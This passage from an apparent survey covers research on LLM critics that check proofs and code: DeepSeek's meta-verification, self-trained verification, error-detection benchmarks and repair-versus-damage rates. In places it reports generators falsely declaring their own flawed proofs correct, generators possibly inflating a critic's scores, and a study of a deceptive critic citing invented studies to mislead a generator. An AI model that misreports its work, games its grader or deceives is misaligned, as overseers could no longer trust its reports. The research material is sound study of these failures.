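Shao and colleagues next used the critic's scores as a reward to train a proof generator. When they asked the generator to write a proof and review it in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the self-review too, giving the proof's score a weight of 0.76 and the self-review's a weight of 0.24. The self-review was scored as R_score × R_meta, as before.

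Under this scheme, a worthless proof earns 0 if the generator labels it correct and 0.24 if the generator accurately describes its faults. A correct proof that the generator labels correct earns 1, so the generator gains much more by fixing errors than by only reporting them.

### Labelling new proofs without mathematicians

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler, so the critic needs new and harder examples. Having mathematicians label all of them would be slow. Shao and colleagues replaced this work with a procedure that uses many reviews of each proof:

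1. The critic reviews the proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each review that reports a fault m times. A review counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least k of the reviews with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no review reports a fault that survives checking, the proof gets a 1. Any other proof goes to a mathematician or is thrown away.

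For example, suppose five of eight reviews give a proof full marks and three give it 0 because of a gap in one step. If the checks confirm two of those three and k is 2, the proof's label is 0, even though most reviews gave it full marks.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figure. The risk is that all n reviews miss an error, so the proof gets a label of 1 and the next critic is trained to accept that kind of error.

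### Why 64 reviews?

For the hardest problems, the finished model runs a large search in which it acts as both generator and critic. It writes 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its reviews, preferring reviews that report faults. It writes one revised proof from each pair, for a total of 512 new proofs per round. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 of its reviews, or after 16 rounds.

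Repeated reviews help because a critic may catch a subtle error in only a few of them. If 64 independent reviews each have a 5% chance of catching an error, the chance that they all miss it is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. If each has only a 1% chance, they all miss it about 53% of the time.

If the critic invents a fault in 1% of its reviews of a correct proof, that proof passes all 64 reviews only 53% of the time. At 5%, it passes about 4% of the time, and the search would keep rewriting proofs that were already right. So a rule that requires unanimous acceptance needs a critic that almost never invents faults, which makes meta-verification more useful here than for a single review.

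Repeated reviews are far from independent because they all come from one model. In Kong and colleagues' results, a single review by their final critic accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of invalid ones. When eight reviews all had to accept a proof, the critic accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of invalid ones. Independent reviews with the same error rates would have accepted only 19% of the valid proofs and rejected nearly all of the invalid ones. Repeating the review caught more invalid proofs and rejected only slightly more valid ones, but most of the invalid proofs that one review missed also got past the other seven.

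### Who graded DeepSeek's results?

Some of DeepSeek's results come from mathematicians and others from the system's own critic.

| Test | Result | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Mathematicians |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Mathematicians |
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points | Mathematicians |
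| IMO-ProofBench, basic half | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think | Mathematicians |
| 91 in-house contest problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category | The system's critic |
| 31 problems proposed for the IMO in 2024 | Better proofs with more rounds of revision | The system's critic |

The contest results are strong evidence that the whole system works. The best human score on that Putnam was 90. Shao and colleagues report that the model's proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 reviews, and that on the others it typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. But the contests don't show how much meta-verification contributed, because there was no comparison with the same system trained without it.

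The evidence that proofs improve over successive revisions is weaker. The generator had been trained to raise this critic's scores, so higher scores from the same critic could partly reflect features it tends to score highly rather than better proofs.

A later system shows that even separate graders can share a mistake. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a similar search with NVIDIA's Nemotron models. The search accepts a proof only if all 16 reviews give it full marks. Their training data included 52,016 examples of meta-verification, though they dropped the reward for self-review. At the 2026 IMO, the official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The system's own reviews had implied a total of about 32, as had a separate jury of models. Both totals were close to the official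 score, but both included too much credit for the two unsolved problems, so consulting the jury would not have exposed the error.

### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

DeepSeek's method needs mathematicians to grade the critic's analyses. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses reference solutions instead. A model that can't find the flaw in an answer often can when it is given a correct solution for comparison. The paper's method, self-trained verification, is meant to teach the critic to find flaws without seeing a correct solution.

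The teacher and the student are the same model with different prompts. The student sees a problem and the generator's answer, and writes a verdict and a critique. The teacher sees the reference solution as well. At each point in the student's review, training compares the probabilities that the two assign to the next token, then adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The full objective is to minimise

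L(θ) = E[D(V_θ(· | x, y) ‖ V*(· | x, y, y*))] + λL_RL(θ).

V_θ is the student, V* is the teacher, x is the problem, y is the generator's answer and y* is the reference solution. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they match. L_RL comes from ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts, and λ sets its weight. After training, the critic works without reference solutions.

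In one example, a sequence begins 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2020, and every later term is the average of the previous 2,020 terms. The task is to find the whole-number part of the limit. The generator's solution assumed that the limit was the plain average of the first 2,020 terms and gave 1010. The untrained critic accepted this answer, but the trained critic rejected it, pointing to that assumption and explaining that repeated averaging leads to a different limit. The right answer is 1347, because the later starting terms stay in the average for longer and so count for more.

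### Why copying the teacher's reviews failed

A simpler approach is to train the student to reproduce reviews written by the teacher. Wu and Raghunathan tried this and, as with CTRL's supervised training, found no gain in the generator's final accuracy. They attribute this to the student learning only how to continue the teacher's text, when in use it has to continue its own. Once it writes something the teacher wouldn't have written, it faces a situation its training didn't cover. Comparing the two models on the student's own text avoids this problem. Wu and Raghunathan don't claim that imitating written examples always fails.

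What the student learns may not come from the reference solution, either. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) raises this doubt about generators that learn from a better-informed copy of themselves. It cites work by Shrestha and Tessier that traced such gains to the transfer of a "thinking mode" rather than to the extra information. A good test for critics would be to give the teacher a solution to a different problem, but Wu and Raghunathan don't report doing this.

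### How much did it help?

Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both generator and critic, and chose two sets of mathematics problems by how often it solved them. It succeeded in fewer than 20% of its attempts on the "Hard" problems and never on the "Hardest". Each set had about 150 test problems. The generator and critic took turns for up to 20 rounds, stopping when the critic first accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the final answer was correct.

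| System | Hard maths | Hardest maths | Hard science | Hardest science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no critic | | | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained critic | 20.6 | | 11.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained critic | 27.4 | 5.5 | 42.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, no critic | 17.8 | 2.7 | 25.1 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, no critic | | | 23.6 | 8.0 |

With the trained critic, the 8B model beat an unaided model four times its size in mathematics and one about 30 times its size in science. But the larger models answered only once, while the 8B model could revise for up to 20 rounds, so the comparisons don't give them equal computation. Comparing the two critics is fairer. On Hard mathematics, training raised accuracy from 20.6% to 27.4%, a gain of about a third. The paper's headline claim that accuracy roughly doubled describes its best case in mathematics.

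The improvement was much more striking in science, where the trained critic raised accuracy on the Hardest problems from 1.5% to 21.0% and the untrained critic made almost no difference. In mathematics, training the critic only on verdicts helped slightly.

Much smaller critics also worked. On Hard mathematics, the 8B generator reached 26.4% with a trained 4B critic, only one point less than with the trained 8B critic. With a trained 1.7B critic it reached 21.7%, about the same as with the untrained 8B critic. Because the critic runs in every round, a smaller one saves compute each time.

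### Better verdicts or better critiques?

Like Xi and colleagues, Wu and Raghunathan measured the critic's advice separately from its judgment by supplying correct verdicts. Their test used the Hard mathematics problems and varied only the critique. In the baseline, the generator was told only that its solution appeared to be incorrect. Critiques from the untrained critic raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over this baseline, and critiques from the trained critic raised it by another 3.2 points.

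Training therefore improved the critiques themselves. The untrained critic's advice was already fairly useful when something else decided which answers needed it. Wu and Raghunathan also found that the trained critic was more often right when it accepted an answer, which would help any loop that stops once the critic accepts. They did not run the correct-verdict test on science, so it can't show what caused the much larger gain there.

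The trained critic still makes things up. In another example, a watch loses two and a half minutes a day, and the task is to find the correction it needs after several days. The generator used the 140 hours that had passed on the watch instead of the slightly longer time that had really passed. The trained critic was right to reject the answer, but its critique first called the 140 hours a miscalculation, then worked it out again and got 140 hours. It then mentioned that the correction should depend on the actual elapsed time, but muddled this point with advice to count in days instead of hours, so a generator could easily act on the wrong part of the critique.

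### Is revising better than starting again?

A loop of 20 rounds uses a lot of computation that could instead be used to generate new attempts. Wu and Raghunathan compared r rounds of revision with r + 1 separate attempts. From the separate attempts, the system chose one that the critic accepted, or a random one if the critic accepted none. Revision worked better for the original Qwen3-8B. The trained critic improved both methods, since choosing among attempts also depends on good verdicts.

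Starting again worked better for one generator, a version of Qwen3-8B that had already been trained on similar problems using reinforcement learning that rewarded only its first answer. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that it had never learned to use feedback. A good critic may therefore be of limited use to a generator that hasn't learned to respond to it.

The fix was to keep training the generator inside the loop while leaving the critic unchanged. The generator was rewarded when its final answer was correct. This improved both its revised answers and its first attempts, which it makes before seeing any review. First-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on Hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest. The same amount of extra ordinary training produced no gain.

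The trained critic accounted for only part of this. In another run, the generator trained in the loop with its own reviews, so no model saw a reference solution. Averaged over the two sets, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained critic. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 39.4% with the generator's own reviews and 43.3% with the trained critic. Most of the improvement in first attempts seems to come from practice at revising, while better critiques seem to matter more over many rounds.

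### Does meta-verification work?

Wu and Raghunathan also tried rewarding their critic through meta-verification, and it had little effect on the generator's accuracy. Their experiment wasn't a close test of DeepSeek's method, although the result seems to contradict DeepSeek's. They had no access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they used GPT-5.2, a general model not specially trained for the job. Their critic was also a small model.

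General models can be poor judges of critiques. Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 critiques of known quality, each about a pair of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5-mini 49% when asked directly whether a critique was sound. When they compared each critique's main points with a human reviewer's, they were right 92% and 86% of the time. The sample is small and the test did not include GPT-5.2, but a meta-verifier with no reference critique could plausibly have given Wu and Raghunathan's critic a very noisy reward.

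The better results for rewarding reasons mostly come from studies that gave the checking model a reference to compare those reasons with. Kong and colleagues used experts' analyses, and Lai and colleagues used reference explanations. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a judge for matching human reviewers' reasons as well as their verdicts, and the share of those reasons that it reproduced rose from 25% to 37%. DeepSeek's meta-verifier had no reference when it checked a review, but it had been trained on experts' grades. Self-trained verification also relies on a well-informed model, which gives guidance on every token of a review instead of one grade at the end.

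The two studies also measured different things. DeepSeek measured whether the cited faults were real, and Wu and Raghunathan measured whether the generator ended up with the right answer. Both results could be true, because a critic could stop inventing faults without helping the generator get more answers right. Neither study had people count how often the finished critic invented faults. A fair comparison would train both kinds of critic from the same model, use a meta-verifier trained on experts' grades, and have mathematicians check the faults each critic reports.

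## How often do critics miss errors or report false ones?

Critics often miss errors and report false ones when the material is difficult. On university-level proofs chosen for being hard to judge, leading models of mid-2026 accepted between 26% and 62% of the invalid proofs and rejected between 4% and 33% of the valid ones. The rates are much lower on easier material, so interpreting an error rate requires knowing which answers the critic reviewed. Most of the measurements come from general models prompted to act as critics, not from models trained to critique.

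### Verdict, location and revision

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why one number isn't enough. Dennis and Edward each take 48 minutes to mow a lawn, and Shawn takes 24. How many lawns can they mow together in two hours? A model worked out that Dennis and Edward would mow 2.5 lawns each, rounded both figures down to 2, added Shawn's 5 and answered 9. The rounding is the mistake, because the two half-lawns add up to a whole one, which makes the right answer 10.

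The critic in the original example spotted this. Suppose instead that it had rejected the 9 because it misread Shawn's time as 30 minutes, which would give him only 4 lawns. It would get full marks on a test that scores only verdicts, since the 9 was still wrong, but none on a test of whether it located the error. A generator that followed its advice would answer 8, so the critique would also fail a test based on the revision.

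Verdicts are the easiest to test, since researchers only need to know which answers are right. Testing whether a critic can locate errors requires experts to mark them first. Revisions are easy to test when the right answers are known, but the result also depends on the reviser's skill.

### What a right verdict can hide

The early benchmarks relied mainly on judgments that were easy to score. CriticBench (2024) compares critics' verdicts on 3,825 test items with known answers. GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 78.75% on it, according to *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024). In CriticEval (2024), critics give scores on 3,608 items. It also tests revisions, but separately from the critiques.

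Tang, Li and colleagues checked how much CriticBench's method misses. They had Qwen2.5-72B review solutions to 100 competition problems and asked graduate students in science and mathematics to judge the critiques.

| | Good critique | Poor critique |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Wrong verdict | 14.6% | 4.1% |

The verdict was right 81.3% of the time, but about a third of those verdicts came with a poor critique. In the bottom row, where the verdict was wrong, the students marked a critique as poor only if its analysis contradicted the verdict. A critique that approved every step of a wrong solution therefore counted as good, so the true share of good critiques must be lower than the table shows.

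The RealCritic benchmark scores the corrected solution that a model writes after critiquing the original. It has 2,093 solutions to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. About half are already correct, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored 55.1% and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 65.6%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six models scored below 50%, so they would have scored higher by leaving the solutions unchanged.

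GPT-4o also scored higher when it answered the same questions from scratch (58.6%) than when it worked from the solutions. o1-mini scored 59.3% from scratch and did better with the solutions. These are old models, but the comparison is worth repeating with new ones, because a model that can already solve the problem may produce a good correction without having understood what was wrong.

### Finding the first wrong step

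*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether critics can locate errors. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions from 12 open models. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step, if any, in each solution. The critic has to name that step or report that there is no error. The benchmark ignores later steps because it is often unclear whether a valid deduction from a false premise should count as wrong.

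The labels also showed that solutions with the right final answer can contain wrong steps. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% of those to school problems had a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. A critic trained to judge solutions by their final answers learns to accept these flawed solutions.

The next table gives results for four models on the easiest and hardest sets. "Located" is the share of flawed solutions in which the model correctly identified the step with the error, and "false alarm" is the share of correct solutions in which it reported an error.

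| Model | School problems: located | False alarm | Omni-MATH: located | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 2.1% | 74.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 8.8% | 45.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 49.8% | 3.1% | 19.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4% | 93.8% | 32.0% | 99.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B found more of the olympiad-level errors than Qwen2.5-Math-72B, but only because it marked nearly everything as wrong. The false alarms are false rejections in the usual sense. Not all of the missed errors are false acceptances, because a critic also counts as missing an error when it rejects a flawed solution but blames the wrong step.

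Newer benchmarks label more steps. PRMBench has 83,456 step labels on 6,216 problems, according to *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), and tests for particular faults such as circular logic. According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), Hard2Verify labels every step of 200 proofs that frontier models wrote for olympiad and Putnam problems.

### Explaining the error

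A critic can name the faulty step without knowing what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects long solutions in which experts confirmed the reasoning or marked the errors. The solutions cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Some of the errors are ones that models made when solving problems. In other cases, experts wrote the flawed solutions, or models inserted flaws that experts then reviewed.

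Each critic gave a verdict and described any error it found, and a Claude model decided whether the description matched the expert's. The table shows the best result on each test, which didn't always come from the same critic. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines both kinds of wrong verdict, so these scores don't show how many were false acceptances and how many were false rejections.

| Material | Verdicts (F1) | Errors explained | Errors explained by human experts |
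|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | |
| University mathematics | 0.87 | 87% | |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with a right verdict but wrong reasons | | 40% | 26% |

In the last row, the model reviews an argument that correctly calls a program right or wrong but gets the reasons wrong. This is close to a meta-verifier's job, which makes the row especially relevant to training critics. The best general model succeeded only 40% of the time. The human experts did worse, so some of the cases may be ambiguous.

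Ambiguity affects the science results too. When Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 both the correct and the flawed solution, it agreed with the solution's author about the first error 78.5% of the time. The best score without the correct solution was 69.1%. Some of the remaining "misses" probably reflect disagreement over how to describe the error or where it begins.

### Judging whole proofs

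*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers harder reasoning with IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad solutions that people had graded from 0 to 7. A model sees the problem and a solution, but no reference solution or marking guide, and classifies the solution as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The best model, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

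A grader can rank models well and still be a poor judge of when a single answer is finished. The paper's own automatic grader gave 14 models average marks that had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the averages from human graders. But it had reference solutions and marking guides, and averaging over 30 problems hides mistakes on individual proofs.

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked models only to accept or reject proofs, which came from IMO-GradingBench and two similar collections. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 87.7%, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B reached 76.6%. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. They did so at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models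 on average, while the rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

Gemini did much worse on the university-level proofs that Kong and colleagues collected, where its figures give a balanced accuracy of 71.5%. The test has 888 proofs with expert verdicts and analyses. For the last column of this table, a model compared each critique with the expert's analysis.

| Model | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
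|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.1% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

If half of a set of proofs were invalid, about 25% of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepted would be invalid, as would about 39% of those Claude Opus 4.8 accepted. When GPT-5.5 rejected an invalid proof, its reasons were wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time.

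These rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary sample, because Kong and colleagues selected for difficult cases. They had one model review each proof repeatedly and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. The results are from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

Training can help a critic miss fewer errors and report fewer false ones. On the 94 proofs that Kong and colleagues held out to test their critic, GPT-5.5 rejected 36.8% of the valid proofs and accepted 20.0% of the invalid ones. Their trained critic had lower rates of both mistakes when a proof had to be accepted in all eight of its reviews.

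### Why critics reject correct proofs

Many false rejections happen because the critic is too strict, not because it can't follow the mathematics. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected, and found that in 94 of them it had treated something harmless as a serious error, such as a conventional omission or an unusual but equivalent way of stating something.

The prompt can greatly affect how often critics miss errors or report false ones. Naik and colleagues found that a prompt demanding strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mostly because the model rejected more correct proofs. They suggest that a model checking each step separately can miss the wider structure that resolves an apparent problem.

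In research mathematics, it can be unclear whether the critic is wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a system on 21 proofs. The system found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. One of the other three valid proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the system objected because the stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero. The human expert had accepted the proof because specialists normally assume that these entries are positive. The objection was pedantic, but the proof did rely on an assumption it never stated.

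### What makes an error hard to find?

Omitted steps are hard for a critic to catch because there is no false sentence to object to. The critic may supply the missing argument itself and then judge the repaired proof. Naik and colleagues saw gpt-oss-120b do this with a proof that left out some cases. One of their remedies uses this habit by prompting the model to repair the proof and then reject the original if it needed any real repairs.

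A false lemma can be hard to spot if it is true in the examples that come to mind first. One plausible but false lemma is that removing one connection from any tree-shaped network can split it into two parts of similar size. This is true for a long chain but not for a star, in which every outer point connects only to the centre, so removing a connection always cuts off a single point. Another of the prompts includes an instruction for the critic to test each lemma on small cases like these.

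Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that would expose 140 known errors and found that no single prompt was enough. A set of 12 caught nearly all of the errors, but the strictest prompt caught only 108. The prompts that were good at finding errors also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Accepting a proof if at least 8 of 12 reviews accepted it gave a better balance between missed errors and false ones, and raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1%. This suggests that the models could often have found the errors they missed if they had been prompted differently.

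Sometimes critics do lack the knowledge they need. In the Lojban test, o3 was the only model to match the human experts. Reference solutions can help with unfamiliar material, though a weak critic may not be able to use them. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed less with expert graders when given a reference solution and marking scheme than when given neither. The models often failed to follow the reference and made things up instead.

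A critic can also miss an error because it would make the same one. In another of Naik and colleagues' examples, the critic repeated a proof's invalid step almost word for word and approved it. Adding more critics may not help much if they tend to miss the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers' mistakes, cites a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

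A model can avoid an error in its own work and still miss it in someone else's. Kong and colleagues found that incomplete arguments and similar structural faults caused only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures when it wrote proofs, but accounted for 25 of the 112 invalid proofs it wrongly accepted. Across 11 models, those that wrote better proofs were usually better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they also tended to reject more valid ones.

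### What can planted errors show?

Researchers often plant errors in correct solutions so that they know what the critic should find. Ospanov and colleagues started with reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose a target mark for each new solution and added errors that should lower its score to that mark, such as using a lemma without justifying it. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions.

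On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. Models can mark too generously even when they have the marking scheme. In single attempts, three of the four models in one comparison gave, on average, between 1.35 and 2.24 marks too many out of 7.

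Planting errors lets researchers vary one error at a time and compare a flawed solution with a nearly identical correct one. If a critic repeatedly overlooks planted gaps in a case analysis, that is good evidence of a specific weakness, but much weaker evidence of how often the critic will fail in use, which depends on the mistakes its generator makes. A planted error may also clash with the correct steps around it, whereas a generator usually builds the rest of its argument on its own errors. Recchia and colleagues add that the errors in their datasets may differ from those a deceptive model would produce.

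*Checking the Checkers* reports that one reward model accepted only 2.0% of solutions with planted errors but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A different model, used as a verifier on competition mathematics, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The systems and tests differ, so the difference in missed errors can't be attributed to planting alone, but the 2.0% rate may not hold for natural errors.

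A sample of natural errors can still be unrepresentative. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions because the experts couldn't agree on them, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept hard cases. Measuring how far to trust a critic's acceptance requires testing the critic on an ordinary sample of its own generator's answers, including the revised ones it will see later in the loop.

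## When does a critique help the generator, and when does it spoil a correct answer?

Critiques raise accuracy when they lead the generator to correct more answers than it spoils. Whether that happens depends partly on how many answers were right at the start, so the same critic can help a weak generator and harm a strong one.

Many generators abandon a correct answer when a critic confidently criticizes it, and many keep a wrong answer even after a critic has explained the mistake. Prompting them to be cautious tends to reduce useful changes as well as harmful ones. Training that rewards both correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones has worked better.

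### Four possible outcomes

After a revision, a wrong answer may have become right or stayed wrong, and a right answer may have stayed right or become wrong. The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right. The damage rate, d, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If p is the share of first answers that are right, accuracy changes by

(1 − p)r − pd.

This is positive only when p is below r / (r + d), the break-even accuracy.

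The invented critic from the first section rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the generator revises only the rejected answers, and repairs 30% of the wrong answers it revises and spoils 40% of the right ones, then r is 21% and d is 4%. The table shows what happens to 100 answers.

| Right at the start | Repaired | Spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8 | 0.8 | 36.0 |
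| 60 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 66.0 |
| 90 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 88.5 |

The break-even accuracy is 84%. Above that, so few answers are wrong that even a low damage rate cancels the benefit of repairing them. In practice, the repair rate r and the damage rate d also change with the questions. Even when starting accuracy is low, critique doesn't help if the problems are too hard for the generator to repair any of its answers.

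### An early test with 76,000 critiques

*Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024) provides some of the clearest evidence on starting accuracy, using small models and mathematics problems. To get flawed solutions for a critic to learn from, the researchers had Llama3-8B solve problems repeatedly until it made mistakes, continue correct solutions with more randomness from a chosen step, or deliberately insert a particular kind of error. GPT-4o then wrote the critiques, with help from a correct solution, the likely location of the error or a description of the error.

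To filter the critiques, the researchers had the generator use each critique of a flawed solution to revise it ten times, and kept the critique only if more than 30% of the revisions were correct. This removes unhelpful critiques, but also valid ones about problems that are too hard for the generator. For correct solutions, they kept a critique only if it approved every step. They ended up with 76,321 critiques, and crowd workers judged 1.2% of a sample to be low quality.

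The researchers trained an 8B critic on this data, and trained the generator on about 8,000 examples of revising an answer in response to a critique. The next table shows the results as percentages of all problems. The study reports accuracy and how often critiques led to repairs, and we calculated the share of problems where a correct answer was spoiled by subtracting.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
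| Right at the start | 54.8 | 17.2 |
| Repaired | 14.0 | 13.4 |
| Spoiled | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Right after revision | 63.3 | 24.3 |

On MATH, the generator changed about 37% of its correct answers to wrong ones, a rate similar to that with CTRL's supervised critic in programming. Accuracy still rose by seven points because so few of the initial answers were correct. At these rates, revision lowers accuracy if the generator starts above about 30% on MATH or 76% on GSM8K.

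A later experiment in the same study came close to testing those figures. The researchers trained the generator further on correct answers, including some it had reached with the critic's help, which raised its unaided accuracy to 31.3% on MATH and 75.5% on GSM8K. Adding the critic then raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K. The researchers suggest that the generator had already learned what the critic could teach it. That may be true, but the generator's accuracy was also now close to the break-even point on both benchmarks, where the formula predicts almost no gain.

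The critic also helped much more with difficult problems than with the easiest ones, where it made little difference. The researchers sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how many of 100 attempts the generator got right. In a separate test, a 3B critic helped generators of up to 14B. With larger generators, its benefit shrank on GSM8K but remained substantial on the harder MATH problems.

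### Advising an agent while it works

The critics above review finished answers. A coding agent, which edits files and runs commands over many steps, can waste most of its effort on a bad plan before there is an answer to review. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, therefore trained small critics to advise agents every 5 or 10 steps and left the agents unchanged.

The critic reads the work so far and checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command. It then gives a sentence or two of advice on each error it finds, without writing code or commands. After 100 of the 150 permitted steps, the system also reminds the agent to submit its work soon.

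Gandhi and colleagues first trained the critics to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. They then had the 4B critic write ten critiques at a time and trained it to prefer the critique Claude judged most correct and clear to the one Claude judged worst. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with hidden tests.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Trained 8B critic |
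|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

The trained critics helped all six agents, including some many times the critics' size. Each figure is the better of two results, one with advice every 5 steps and one with advice every 10, which makes the critics look slightly better than they are. All the agents started below 22%, so they had far more failures to fix than successes to lose.

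Some of GLM-4.7-Flash's improvement probably came from the critic telling it to finish, rather than from good advice about code. It submitted a solution in only 36% of its runs without a critic, compared with 70% with the untrained critic and 79% with the trained 4B critic.

Bad advice can also derail a run that would have succeeded. The untrained 4B critic lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 3.6 points, so the agent lost at least 18 tasks it had solved alone. Gandhi and colleagues found that the untrained 8B critic nearly always flagged a lack of verification and told the agent to run the tests, even when this interrupted useful work. It also invented commands in 19.3% of its outputs, but stopped doing so after training.

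In one successful case, an agent used a command to add a method to a file, but the command silently inserted another copy each time it matched. The trained critic identified the agent's repeated use of the wrong tool and suggested rewriting the file instead, which solved the task.

More detailed advice works better if the critic is strong enough to solve the task itself. With Claude Opus 4.6 as critic, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of the tasks when the advice was general and 40.6% when it could include code. But in 23 of 50 tasks that Gandhi and colleagues examined, the agent had copied more than 30% of its final code from the detailed advice. When Claude offered several fixes without choosing one, the agent picked the wrong one and confidently submitted it. With the trained 8B critic, general advice worked better, by 1.2 points for one agent and 0.6 for another.

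### Giving up a right answer

A critic can mislead a generator unintentionally. In one case from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model correctly answered 17 to a problem about counting circles. The reviewer confidently objected that some of the circles must coincide, and the model changed its answer to 7.

*Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a generator abandons a right answer when the critic is trying to mislead it. The same model acted as both generator and critic. In one setting, the critic attacked only right answers, so the fall in accuracy divided by the starting accuracy gives the share of right answers the generator abandoned. The critic either wrote in a scholarly style, citing invented studies and statistics, or raised doubts in ordinary conversation. The generator's instructions were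 to assess the feedback critically and revise only when warranted.

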